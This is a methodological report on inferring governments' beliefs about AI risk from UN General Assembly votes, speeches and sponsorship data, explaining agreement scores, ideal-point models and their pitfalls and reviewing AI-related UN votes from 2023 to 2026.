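# Measuring governments' changing beliefs about AI risk from diplomatic texts and votes

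## What governments believe, what they want and what they say

Governments seldom publish estimates of how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, so researchers study their beliefs through votes at the United Nations (UN), speeches by leaders and ministers, written submissions to UN bodies, and declarations that states sign at summits. Political scientists developed most of these methods to study foreign policy in general, and researchers have only recently applied them to AI.

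An outsider can't tell from a vote count alone whether governments are becoming more worried about AI or coming to agree about it. If more states vote for a resolution on AI safety this year than last year, more of them may now think AI is dangerous. But the same increase could occur because the sponsors softened the text until nobody objected, or because a large state pressured countries that receive its aid.

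### Belief, preference and position

In this report, a government's beliefs are what it takes to be true or likely, for example that advanced AI could escape human control. Its preferences are the outcomes or policies it wants, given its beliefs and interests. Its positions are what it publicly says, signs or votes for. Salience is how much attention it gives a subject, and is separate from the other three. For example, a minister can talk about AI for half an hour without revealing any view on whether it is dangerous.

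International relations scholars have long distinguished preferences from positions. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), Moravcsik defined a state's preferences as its ranking of the possible outcomes of international politics, and separated them from the "transient bargaining positions" of everyday diplomacy. Preferences in this sense do not depend on what other states are doing, whereas positions nearly always do. Moravcsik complained that scholars used the word "preferences" inconsistently. This can still mislead readers, because a paper that estimates "preferences" from UN votes directly measures positions.

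Researchers infer governments' preferences from their behaviour because, as Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) point out in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, nobody can observe preferences directly. Inferring a government's beliefs takes two steps, from position to preference and then from preference to belief. The second step requires knowing the government's interests, which cannot be learned from a vote alone.

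Positions can also change for reasons largely unrelated to belief. Baturo and colleagues compare President Obama's speeches to the UN in 2012, when he warned that nobody could contain a nuclear-armed Iran, and in 2013, when he offered diplomacy and mutual respect. American and Iranian officials were holding secret talks, which probably explain the change of tone better than any new estimate of the Iranian programme does.

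"The government believes" is shorthand, because a digital ministry, a trade ministry and a general staff may hold different views of AI. Moravcsik allowed for "disaggregated" states, in which regulators, central banks and other bodies run partly independent foreign policies. In a UN vote, the beliefs that matter are those of whoever writes the delegation's instructions.

Votes can be a poor guide to beliefs. Suppose a draft resolution calls for an international agency to inspect the largest AI training runs and also promises developing countries access to computing power. Governments A and B both put the chance of advanced AI escaping human control within twenty years at one in ten. A has no AI industry, so inspection would place no burden on it and would give it some control over foreign companies it cannot regulate. It votes yes. B votes no because it is home to two of the leading companies,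 fears that inspectors would leak their methods to a rival, and would rather regulate the companies itself. Government C regards AI escaping control as science fiction but votes yes because it wants the computing power. An analyst who inferred beliefs from the votes alone would group A with C, even though A and B have the same estimate of the risk.

How much a vote reveals depends on how differently worried and unworried governments would have voted. Suppose half of all governments are worried, and 90% of the worried ones and 85% of the others would support a mild resolution (these numbers are invented too). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a government which voted yes is worried is 0.90 × 0.5 divided by (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5), or about 51%, up from 50% before the vote. If the resolution were more demanding, and 70% of the worried and 30% of the unworried would support it, a yes vote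 would raise the probability to 70%. Support for a demanding measure is therefore better evidence of worry than support for a mild one, and most General Assembly resolutions demand little because they are not binding. But votes on demanding measures also depend on what each government stands to lose, as B's vote did, so the analyst gains the extra information only by comparing governments with similar stakes.

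### From a ministry's assessment to a public act

The chain begins with officials who form a view of what AI might do. A government without specialists may have no such view, in which case its vote does not reflect any belief about loss of control. Where a view exists, ministries weigh it against commercial, military and diplomatic interests. Moravcsik stresses that every government represents some groups more fully than others, so a strong domestic AI industry may influence the result more than the safety assessment does. The resulting position also omits probabilities, so an estimate of "one chance in ten" can become an instruction to support a text if the inspection paragraph is removed.

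The foreign ministry then instructs its delegation, and some information is lost for practical reasons. In *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, Heraty and Kilby studied more than a million individual Assembly votes cast between 1960 and 2024. Since 1954 a delegation has been able to tell the UN Secretariat afterwards how it had meant to vote, which changes the record but not the outcome. Most of these amendments come from states that failed to vote. Some delegates lack instructions, and some press the wrong button. On Christmas Eve 2024 the Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours, 38 of them by roll call, and the United States later corrected two of its votes on paragraphs of a nuclear war resolution from yes to no. Heraty and Kilby also cite research by Diana Panke showing that states with small, understaffed missions often skip votes out of necessity. Poorer countries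 therefore account for most of the missing votes.

States also coordinate their positions with allies. Many negotiate through blocs, such as the European Union or the Group of 77 and China (G77), a coalition of developing countries. A bloc's position combines a state's interests with those of the other members and hides the differences among them, and the bloc may avoid a subject that would split it. States also face pressure from outside their blocs. Heraty and Kilby recount that since 1983, US law has required the State Department to identify key UN votes each year and has required aid officials to consider countries' records on them. Countries side with the United States more often on those votes than on others. A weak state caught between great powers can also skip a vote, which commits it to less than abstaining would.

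The last link is the negotiation of the text, which Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann (2017) describe in *The GA Handbook*, the Swiss mission's guide to Assembly procedure. A sponsor circulates a draft. Delegations propose additions and deletions, and the sponsor or a facilitator gathers these in a "compilation text" that names the state behind each proposal. When delegations cannot agree on new wording, they often fall back on "agreed language", phrases from earlier resolutions. Near the end, the draft may go into a "silence procedure", in which the text counts as agreed if no state objects by a deadline.

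At the formal meeting, the Assembly by default adopts the text without a vote. It holds a recorded vote only if a state asks for a vote. Delegations can then explain their vote, or their position if there was no vote. The text's sponsors may not, so these explanations leave out the reasons of the states that worked hardest for it.

Negotiation thus removes wording that a determined state could not accept and adds wording chosen mainly because everyone has accepted it before. A phrase that recurs for five years may reflect a steady belief or an old compromise that nobody wanted to reopen. The compilation texts would help show which, but when Ruder and colleagues wrote, those from the Assembly's committees were on a website that required a delegate's password, and many of the talks left no record.

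Governments can agree on a text while wanting different things. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI by consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a press account of the meeting, reports that Iraq's delegate then warned on behalf of the G77 that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had compromised on its core priorities, notably help with building capacity and a real part in AI processes. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, emphasized the panel's scientific independence and human rights. In that account, neither delegate raised the possibility of AI escaping human control.

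### The kinds of AI risk

Diplomatic texts use "risk" for at least five different worries:

- Loss of control: an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct or stop it.
- Misuse: the system works as intended, but somebody uses it to do harm, for instance to mount a cyberattack or make a pathogen.
- Autonomous weapons: machines select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.
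- Inequality of access: countries without computing power, data or trained people fall behind.
- Harm to rights: governments or companies use AI to watch people, or it treats some groups unfairly.

These worries can lead to opposing policies. A government alarmed about unequal access wants AI to spread faster, while one alarmed about loss of control may want its development to slow down. Both would score high on a general index of "concern about AI risk", so an analyst might report that their views had converged.

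Official wording makes the kinds of risk hard to separate. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI summit in 2023, mentions deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control in the same sentence. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 2024 General Assembly resolution on the dangers of "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use", a phrase that could cover nearly everything on the list. He also finds that international texts on AI routinely set opportunities against risks, whichever body produced them. If that pairing is a convention, the word "risk" in a text is poor evidence that the governments behind it are worried.

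"Human control" is also ambiguous. In debates on weapons it usually means that a person decides on the use of force, while in debates on advanced AI it means that people can still direct a system or shut it down. A search for the phrase will return both uses, so a rise in the count could come entirely from the weapons debate.

### Where the evidence arises

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 member states has one vote. Six main committees send draft resolutions to the plenary, which makes every final decision. According to Ruder and colleagues' figures for 2017, the First Committee, on disarmament and security, adopted 50 to 70 resolutions a year, only about half by consensus, while the Second Committee, on economics and development, adopted 35 to 45, mostly by consensus. Drafts on military AI go to the First Committee. A collection of recorded votes on AI will therefore tend to contain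 more about weapons than about development, whatever governments care about most.

Every September, leaders and ministers address the UN General Assembly in the General Debate. No decision depends on these speeches, so states face less outside pressure than when they vote. A Finnish diplomat told Baturo and colleagues that the debate is "the one place where states can speak their mind". They also quote an older judgement that states appear there only "in the guise in which they wish to be known", which is compatible with the diplomat's view.

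The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and has debated AI and international peace since 2023. Because the Council is small, its debates provide evidence mainly about the great powers and whichever states hold the rotating seats.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a result, and each party's statements are more informative than the agreed reports.

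The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and then moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Companies and researchers attend, but Natorski notes that only governments sign the final declarations. The host steers the preparations, and the agenda changes with the host.

The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the technology's risks, opportunities and impact. Their findings are evidence of what the experts think, and are evidence about governments only when governments adopt or dispute them. States discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel. Their statements there are government positions, like the statements they make in other forums.

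### Validity, reliability and measurement error

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer and valid if the answer is correct, a distinction that *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) draws in nearly the same words. Suppose two readers agree on whether each speech in a set expresses alarm over loss of control. Their scores are then reliable, and valid as a measure of what the speakers said, but they may still be a bad measure of what the governments believe.

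Measurement error is the difference between a score and what the researcher meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links random error to poor reliability and systematic error, or bias, to poor validity. A score X can be written as X = T + b + e, where T is the true value, b the bias and e the random error. A delegate who presses the wrong button adds to e, and such slips tend to cancel out across hundreds of votes. If aid pressure pushes the same states in the same direction every time, it adds to b, and averaging over more votes will not remove it.

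Bias is less of a problem when measuring change over time, provided it stays constant. Subtracting an earlier score from a later one gives X₂ − X₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (b₂ − b₁) + (e₂ − e₁). If a government always sounds more alarmed than it is by the same amount, the bias cancels out, but if the bias changes, it distorts the trend. For example, the 2023 Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit and the 2025 Paris meeting the AI Action Summit. A delegation that matched its speeches to these titles would have seemed less alarmed in 2025 even if its beliefs had not changed.

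Researchers can test a measure's validity by asking whether it covers all the relevant parts of the concept, whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept ("convergent validity", which has nothing to do with convergence between states), and whether it accidentally measures something else. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of papers that used large language models to measure social concepts, found that the papers tested validity in limited and inconsistent ways, mostly by checking agreement between measures. Agreement is a weak test for measures of governments' beliefs. Votes and speeches can agree closely because the same foreign ministry wrote the instructions for both.

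A study can limit its claims to what governments say in public. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements on AI by African governments and the African Union, and presents its results as findings about how governments portray AI in public, not as a measure of what they carry out or are able to govern. The researchers considered automated topic models but decided against them because the statements were too few and too mixed in length, language and type to give stable results.

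## How recorded votes are turned into measures of preference

A recorded vote in the General Assembly lists each state's choice as yes, no or abstain. These records go back to 1946 and cover almost every country. Researchers turn them into numbers in two main ways. They score how often two states vote alike, or estimate each state's position on a scale that would account for the whole pattern of votes.

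### Counting agreement

The best-known similarity measure is the S-score, which the political scientists Signorino and Ritter proposed in 1999. An analyst codes a no as −1, an abstention as 0 and a yes as 1, takes the difference between two states' codes on each resolution, squares the differences and adds them up:

S = 1 − Σ(difference)² / 4N

N is the number of resolutions on which both states voted. The largest possible squared difference is 4, for a yes against a no, so S is 0 if the two states opposed each other every time and 1 if they always voted the same way.

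Suppose state A votes yes, yes, yes, no and state B votes yes, abstain, yes, yes. Their codes are (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 0, 1, 1). The squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 4, so S = 1 − 5/16, or 0.69. Now suppose the Assembly also votes on four resolutions that everybody supports. The squared differences still add up to 5 but N has doubled, so S rises to 1 − 5/32, or 0.84, even though neither state's preferences have changed.

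The agenda problem is that the score depends on which resolutions come up as well as on what states think of them. A change in the agenda can make states look further apart even if their views haven't changed. If a war breaks out and the Assembly votes on six resolutions about it, two states that have disagreed about that region for decades will seem to move apart that year and back together the next, when the subject drops off the agenda.

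Papers also use different versions of S. The formula above comes from *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data* (Chupilkin, 2026). *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (Häge and Hug, 2016) sets out the more common version, which uses absolute differences and runs from −1 to 1. That version gives A and B a score of 0.25 on their first four votes. The choice matters most when states abstain often, because squaring the differences makes a yes–no pair count four times as much as a yes–abstain pair, while absolute differences make it count twice as much. Häge and Hug see no compelling reason for the factor of four.

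Some states vote yes on nearly everything, so any two of them will have a high S-score whatever their preferences. Chupilkin had language models vote on past Assembly resolutions as if the models were member states. Three of the models were closest to China by S-score but closest to Russia on an ideal-point scale. China supports about 85% of the contested resolutions the Assembly has adopted, and the three models supported between 78% and 97%, so they often agreed with China simply because both voted yes so often.

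Häge and Hug's remedy is to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. They compare the disagreement an analyst observes, Dₒ, with the disagreement Dₑ that two states would show if each cast its usual mix of votes at random:

agreement = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the variant they prefer, Cohen's kappa, Dₑ is calculated from each state's own shares of yes, no and abstain votes. For A and B on the first four resolutions, Dₒ is 0.375 and Dₑ is 0.3125, so kappa is −0.20, slightly worse than chance. Adding the four unanimous resolutions raises kappa to −0.09, while the −1 to 1 version of S rises from 0.25 to 0.63. The correction therefore considerably reduces the agenda problem but doesn't remove it.

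### The ideal-point model

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) gave each state its own position, called an ideal point, for every year of its membership from 1946 to 2012, instead of scoring states in pairs. The idea comes from exam scoring, where an analyst with enough answers can work out each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time.

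In this model, state i in year t has an ideal point θ, and each resolution has a discrimination β, which expresses how sharply it divides states along the scale. The state's underlying support for the resolution, its latent utility, is

Z = βθ + ε

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It stands for everything that the scale leaves out, such as a delegate's slip or a favour owed to a neighbour.

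Researchers observe only the vote, not Z, and they connect the two by giving each resolution a pair of cutpoints. A state votes yes if Z is above the upper cutpoint, votes no if Z is below the lower one, and abstains if Z is in between. The model is "ordinal" because it places abstention between yes and no without fixing its distance from either.

If a resolution has discrimination 1 and cutpoints at −0.5 and 0.5, a state with an ideal point of 0.8 votes yes when 0.8 + ε exceeds 0.5, which has a probability of 61.8%. It votes no when 0.8 + ε is below −0.5, which has a probability of 9.7%, and abstains the remaining 28.5% of the time. For a state at −0.8, the probabilities of yes and no are reversed, so votes on this resolution distinguish the two states fairly well. If the discrimination were 0, both states would have the same 31% chance of voting yes, and their votes wouldn't help place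 them on the scale. If it were negative, states at the low end of the scale would be more likely to vote yes. Two resolutions can therefore pass by the same margin but divide the Assembly along quite different lines. Unlike a count of agreements, the model can represent this difference.

The ideal points, discriminations and cutpoints are all unknown, so a computer searches for the combination of values that best accounts for the votes. Chupilkin re-estimated the model up to 2025 using 841,403 country votes on 5,555 resolutions. The units and direction of the scale are arbitrary, so Chupilkin set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and put the United States on the positive side.

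Lopsided votes barely affect the estimates. In May 2026 the Assembly adopted a text on industrial development in Africa by 176 votes to 2 with no abstentions, according to *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV*, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' list of the session's votes. That vote can do little more than separate the two objectors from everyone else. In an S-score, it would make nearly every pair of states look slightly more alike.

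The model also smooths each state's estimated position over time. The analyst starts by assuming that every state is probably close to where it was the year before, then adjusts the estimate using the year's votes. This keeps a few odd votes from moving a state's estimate too far, but it also makes a real and sudden change of policy show up late or look smaller than it was, especially if few votes reflect the change.

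### Telling a changed text from a changed state

Suppose the state at 0.8 had a 62% chance of supporting last year's resolution but has only a 42% chance of supporting this year's. The state may have moved from 0.8 to 0.3, or it may have stayed at 0.8 while the sponsors wrote a more demanding text, which moves both cutpoints up by 0.5. Either change gives the same probabilities of 42% yes, 37% abstain and 21% no. Nobody observes these probabilities directly, but the vote totals are ambiguous in the same way. If support in the Assembly drops by a third, the count alone can't show whether governments became less supportive of the idea or the sponsors asked for more.

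Bridging resolutions, which the Assembly votes on repeatedly in nearly the same words, help separate changes in states' positions from changes in the texts. Bailey and colleagues identify these resolutions from the content of the agenda and hold each one's discrimination and cutpoints constant from year to year. If support for a rewritten text falls from 62% to 42% while support for a repeated one stays at 62%, the rewriting is the likely cause, but if both fall to 42%, the states have probably moved. Bridging resolutions also put different years on a common scale. Without them, a year in which every government shifted the same way would look the same as a year in which the texts were harder to support.

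Chupilkin matched texts by computer and found that 1,360 of the 5,555 resolutions, about a quarter, were occurrences of recurring ones. That is plenty for linking votes across sessions on a general scale, though the recurring resolutions mostly concern the Assembly's long-running disputes.

Häge and Hug doubt that repeated texts can serve as reliable bridges between years. The method assumes that one dimension is enough, that this dimension stays the same every year, and that a given ideal point translates into a vote on the repeated text in the same way each time. They cite assessments of similar methods in research on the US Congress, one by Jessee and one by Lewis and Tausanovitch, which found that the necessary assumptions almost never held.

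The last assumption is particularly shaky for AI. A sentence about "advanced AI systems" covers far more capable machines in 2026 than it did in 2023. A government that abstained in 2023 and votes yes on the same words in 2026 may have become more worried, or it may think the words now apply to something more dangerous. The model would record a move by the state in both cases. Someone studying beliefs might want to detect either change, but would still want to know which one occurred, and can't tell from the votes.

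### What the scale measures

Bailey and colleagues say their estimates separate real shifts in foreign policy from noise better than the older similarity measures do, allow better comparisons over time, and depend less on changes in the agenda. They also show that the choice of measure affects conclusions about the democratic peace, the claim that democracies rarely fight each other.

They also claim better face validity, meaning that the results look right to people who know the history. Good Authority's *70 years of United Nations voting in one graph and two apps*, a 2015 account of the estimates, gives examples. The Soviet Union changes course after Gorbachev comes to power, Russia moves closer to the United States after 1991 and away again under Putin, and China moves away from the United States after the Tiananmen Square protests. These results are reassuring, but any decent measure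 should pick up events this large, so they are little evidence of whether the scale could detect a subtle change of view on a technical subject.

The computer places states along an unlabelled line, and researchers have to work out what the line means. According to Good Authority, positions followed the Cold War for the first 45 years and have since corresponded roughly to agreement with a US-led world order. In support of that reading, the United States and Israel sit at one end and Syria, Iran and Cuba at the other, and Bailey and colleagues found that the estimates correlate strongly with measures of liberalism. But positions also depend on what states are voting on. Good Authority attributes much of the large gap between the United States and the average member to the many votes on Israel and the Middle East. A state's score on "the liberal order" therefore also reflects, to a large extent,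 its policy on that region.

Mesquita, Martins and Seabra (2022), in *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data*, question whether the United States is a good yardstick, because it takes a rather small part in the Assembly's work. They also cite research by Lauderdale, who found that scales of this kind don't explain the votes of Russia and India well, and both countries are important to a study of AI.

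Votes may need more than one scale. A two-dimensional model gives each state two ideal points and each resolution two discriminations, so Z = β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + ε. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, looked for a second dimension that was stable, important and interpretable. They found one from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, when the conflict between rich and poor countries divided the Assembly in a way the main scale did not capture. The Non-Aligned Movement and the G77 strongly influenced the agenda then and repeatedly brought the subject to a vote. In other periods a second dimension was sometimes important but neither stable nor easy to interpret. Bailey and Voeten conclude that one dimension is enough for most purposes, but that scholars interested in a particular issue, such as arms control, may do better with estimates made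 for that issue.

That advice applies to AI more than to most subjects. A resolution on autonomous weapons could divide countries that are building them from those that are not, while one on access to computing power could divide rich countries from poor ones. A state's general ideal point might predict its vote on either text fairly well simply because the state tends to vote with the same countries on everything. An accurate prediction would then reflect the state's diplomatic alignment rather than how dangerous its government thinks AI is.

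Other researchers judge measures by how well they predict. *A network approach to measuring state preferences* (Gallop and Minhas, 2021) combines UN votes with alliances, treating them as layers of one network. In a model of conflict between states, the resulting measure predicted held-out cases much better than S-scores or ideal points did. This is a demanding test and a good one for studying war. But alliances are weak evidence of whether a government expects AI to escape human control, so a measure could pass this test and still be useless for tracking beliefs about AI risk.

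### Subjects with few votes

Baturo and colleagues point out that vote-based estimates of general foreign policy preferences rest on the limited number of issues that come to a vote each year. This problem is much worse for estimates of preferences on a single subject.

From the early 1990s to 2010 the Assembly took about 75 recorded votes on resolutions a year. If they all had the discrimination and cutpoints of the worked example, the standard error of a state's ideal point, estimated from its 75 votes, would be roughly 0.13 on a scale where the standard deviation across states is 1. With only three votes on AI in a year, the standard error would be about 0.67, and two states would have to be nearly two standard deviations apart before an analyst could be confident that they differed. A change in one state's position from one year to the next would have to be as large to be detected with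 the same confidence. The real uncertainty would be greater, because this calculation treats each resolution's discrimination and cutpoints as known.

Smoothing makes the estimates steadier without adding information. Suppose a state's true position moves by one unit, and the analyst has assumed that yearly moves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate would shift by about 0.93 in the first year with 75 votes, but by only about 0.36 with three. A chart of estimates based on so few votes would show governments changing their positions on AI slowly, mostly because of the analyst's assumption.

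Some methods can help when data are sparse. Bailey's 2001 method estimates ideal points from a small number of votes. It uses random effects, treating members' positions as draws from a common distribution instead of estimating each one separately. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012), a paper on legislatures, lets a lawmaker's position vary by issue, so that someone can be conservative overall but less so on health. Applied to the UN, this model would give each state a general ideal point and an adjustment for AI.

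With three votes a year, however, the adjustment would usually be too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and a state's estimated "AI position" would be close to its general position. A published table ranking 193 states on AI could in fact be ranking them by their support for the US-led order. Pooling several years of AI votes would make the estimates more precise but would hide the changes the study was meant to find. When a subject has so few votes, it is often better to leave out the scale and report how each state voted on each text.

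### Resolutions adopted without a vote

Most Assembly resolutions are adopted without a vote, so they never enter these models. Hug (2012), in *What's in a vote*, counted 4,478 resolutions adopted without a vote and 1,254 adopted by recorded vote from the 48th to the 64th session, roughly 1993 to 2010. The recorded votes are not a random sample, since resolutions on human rights and the Middle East go to a vote far more often than others. Measures based on recorded votes will therefore overstate how much governments disagree in general.

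This overstatement also distorts trends, because its size depends on the share of resolutions that go to a recorded vote, which has fluctuated between about 10% and almost 50% since 1945. Häge and Hug illustrate the problem with an invented example in which the United States and the Soviet Union each cast the same votes in both of two years, on ten resolutions a year. Only other countries' votes change, so that two resolutions pass by consensus in the first year and four in the second. An analyst who uses all ten resolutions finds a disagreement of 0.40 between the superpowers in both years. One who drops the consensus resolutions finds 0.50 in the first year and 0.67 in the second, so the superpowers appear to drift apart even though only other countries have changed their votes.

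Häge and Hug propose counting a resolution adopted without a vote as a yes from every member. They argue that any state may ask for a vote, so a state that doesn't is on record as accepting the resolution. A reviewer of their article objected that nobody can test this assumption. They answered that leaving out consensus decisions means assuming that recorded votes are representative of the rest, which is also untestable and less plausible. They grant that states may join a consensus under pressure or as part of a trade, perhaps more often than they vote yes for those reasons, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

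The case for counting adoption without a vote as support from every member is strong for measuring how states behave toward each other. It is weaker for measuring belief, which requires knowing why states went along. The resolution that set up the UN's scientific panel on AI in August 2025 passed without a vote, so this rule would count all members as equally in favour, including any that thought the panel pointless but chose not to say so.

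Adding thousands of unanimous yes votes also pushes every pair of states toward perfect agreement, so Häge and Hug combine the rule with the chance correction. The combination can change a study's findings. They re-ran an influential analysis by Alesina and Dollar, which reported that countries voting with the United States received more American aid. With recorded votes alone, neither S nor kappa had a statistically significant effect on aid. When consensus decisions were included, only kappa did. Such results are therefore fragile, and they don't prove that kappa is the better measure, since nobody knows independently how much aid depends on shared preferences.

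Counting every state as a yes when a resolution passes by consensus adds almost nothing to an ideal-point model by itself, because identical votes don't help the model order the states. It can be informative when a text went to a vote in one year and passed by consensus in another. If the wording is the same, the consensus suggests that the former opponents have changed their positions, or at least that they no longer think the matter worth a vote. Such pairs would be worth looking for among resolutions on AI.

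### Amendments, committee votes and sponsors

In a final vote, a delegation has to give one answer on the whole text, even if it dislikes two paragraphs and wants the rest. Votes on amendments or single paragraphs cover narrower questions. If a draft combined inspection of AI training runs with help for poorer countries, a separate vote on the inspection paragraph would be much better evidence of each government's view of inspection than the vote on the full text.

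Monroe, Monroe and Hu show in *Conflict Management and Peace Science* that votes on amendments in committee give more precise scores for countries whose preferences lie away from the centre. This is probably because final texts are written to win large majorities, so countries at one end support nearly all of them and countries at the other oppose the same few. The models then can't separate moderate supporters from ardent ones. Monroe and colleagues recommend using committee and plenary votes together.

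Votes on amendments and parts of resolutions are scarce, however. In the seventeen sessions that Hug examined, the Assembly held 240 separate votes on parts of resolutions, all of them recorded, and decided on 48 amendments, half of them without a vote. Amendments made up about 17% of recorded votes before 1975 and less than 2% from 1993 to 2010. Hug suggests that delegations now settle more of their differences in informal talks, where no votes are held.

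Sponsorship is a possible substitute for votes, because states sponsor drafts whether or not there is a vote. Mesquita and colleagues collected the sponsors of 2,518 drafts from 2009 to 2019. They gave a country 3 points for being an original author of a draft, 2 for joining later but before the last opportunity, 1 for joining at the last opportunity and 0 for not sponsoring, and estimated ideal points from these scores.

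The sponsorship results resembled the vote-based scale in outline, with one group of mostly Western states and a larger group of others, but the ends of the scale were different. European countries stood at one end and G77 members at the other. The United States and Israel fell toward the middle, along with several small island states, because states that sponsor few drafts score near zero, not because their views were moderate. An average member sponsored about 875 drafts in the period, the United States 575 and Israel 465. Austria's score rose while it led the EU group, since a group's chair routinely appears as lead sponsor of the group's drafts.

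A government's absence from a list of sponsors is also harder to interpret than a no vote. The government may have opposed the text, had no interest in it, or had no one free to read it. Mesquita and colleagues concede that membership of a group predicts a country's score so well that a new index adds little, and that the scores hardly change over time. They suggest reading the scores as a measure of how much a country works through multilateral groups.

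Sponsorship data are still useful for AI, because they may be the only record of countries' individual choices on a resolution that passed by consensus. They are most informative when a country sponsors a draft that the rest of its group does not, or when it signed last year's version early but leaves its name off this year's. If the sponsors are the members of the EU or the G77, the list is mainly evidence that the group coordinated its members.

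### Errors in the vote databases

All of these methods assume that the voting record is accurate, but it contains errors. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, checked the datasets that most studies use against the meeting minutes. They found 904 errors in individual countries' votes in the first 48 sessions. East and West Germany were swapped in 25 cases.

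Gaps in coverage do more harm than wrong entries because they vary over time. For roughly two decades from the late 1970s, the most widely used dataset contained 30 votes on paragraphs, while Fjelstul and colleagues found 311. Over the whole period, it contained 100 failed resolutions, while they found 212. Votes on paragraphs and failed resolutions tend to be contentious, so a dataset that includes them in some years and omits them in others will show disagreement rising and falling simply because its coverage changed.

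Better data can reverse a result. Kilby studied whether countries that made concessions to the United States or Japan in UN votes received more money from the Asian Development Bank, and found signs of American influence but no clear Japanese influence. When Fjelstul and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own data, the Japanese effect was statistically significant and the American one no longer was. This fits better with what is known about the bank, whose president has always been Japanese.

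The current version of the *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* covers more than 22,000 plenary decisions up to 2023, including those taken without a vote and those that failed. It does not cover the six main committees, so anyone studying amendments to AI drafts there has to collect the votes from the committees' own records. Researchers must also decide which vote to use when a delegation announces afterwards that it meant to vote differently. Fjelstul and colleagues advise using the vote as cast to study influence over outcomes, and say that the corrected version may suit studies of preferences better. Corrected votes are therefore the natural choice for work on beliefs, although a government can also claim that it voted in error because an ally complained.

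Mistaking one yes for a no changes an S-score by at most 0.013 when there are 75 votes in a year, but by up to 0.33 when there are only three. On a subject with as few votes as AI, a researcher can and should check every entry against the minutes by hand.

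## What the UN votes on AI from 2023 to 2026 show

Between late 2023 and November 2026, the General Assembly and its committees took at least twelve decisions specifically about AI. Three passed without a vote. Of the nine recorded votes, seven were about weapons or other military uses, one was about the membership of a scientific panel, and one was on a Russian text about civilian AI. None was specifically about advanced AI escaping human control.

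Member states vote twice on drafts that start in a main committee, first in the committee, usually in October or November, and then in the plenary, usually in December. The table lists the two votes separately, with counts in the order yes–no–abstain. A dash means the text did not go through a committee or no plenary count was available by early December 2026.

| Date | Subject (lead sponsor) | Committee | Plenary |
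|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Autonomous weapons (Austria) | 164 in favour | 152 in favour |
| March 2024 | Safe AI for sustainable development (United States) | – | No vote |
| July 2024 | Building AI capacity (China) | – | No vote |
| Late 2024 | Autonomous weapons (Austria) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| Late 2024 | AI in the military domain (Netherlands, South Korea) | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| August 2025 | Terms of reference for the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | – | No vote |
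| Late 2025 | Autonomous weapons (Austria) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Late 2025 | AI in the military domain (Netherlands, South Korea) | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| Late 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the scientific panel | – | 117–2–2 |
| October 2026 | Autonomous weapons (Austria) | 163 in favour | – |
| November 2026 | Governance of civilian AI (Russia) | 79–57–47 | – |

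Published vote counts don't always agree. For the 2025 committee vote on military AI, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a tally kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives 163 votes in favour, while *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives 166. Records of sponsors can be less reliable. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the UN library's catalogue entry for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, lists Russia and China as additional sponsors, although Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. The names probably belong to another text, because the entry cites the record of a different meeting from the one at which the Assembly voted.

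### Attendance and the number of yes votes

The resolution on autonomous weapons has the longest series. Plenary support rose from 152 states in 2023 to 166 in 2024, then slipped to 164 in 2025. Committee support started at 164, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. It then fell to 161 and 156 before recovering to 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A researcher would therefore report growing support from the plenary votes but a decline and recovery from the committee votes.

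Attendance probably explains most of this. The 2023 plenary vote took place on 22 December, when many delegates were likely to be away, while the 2024 and 2025 votes took place in the first two days of December. Five more states voted in favour in the 2024 plenary than in that year's committee vote. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on an online forum, attributes the increase to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. It's much more likely that their delegates missed the first vote than that all five states reconsidered autonomous weapons within a month.

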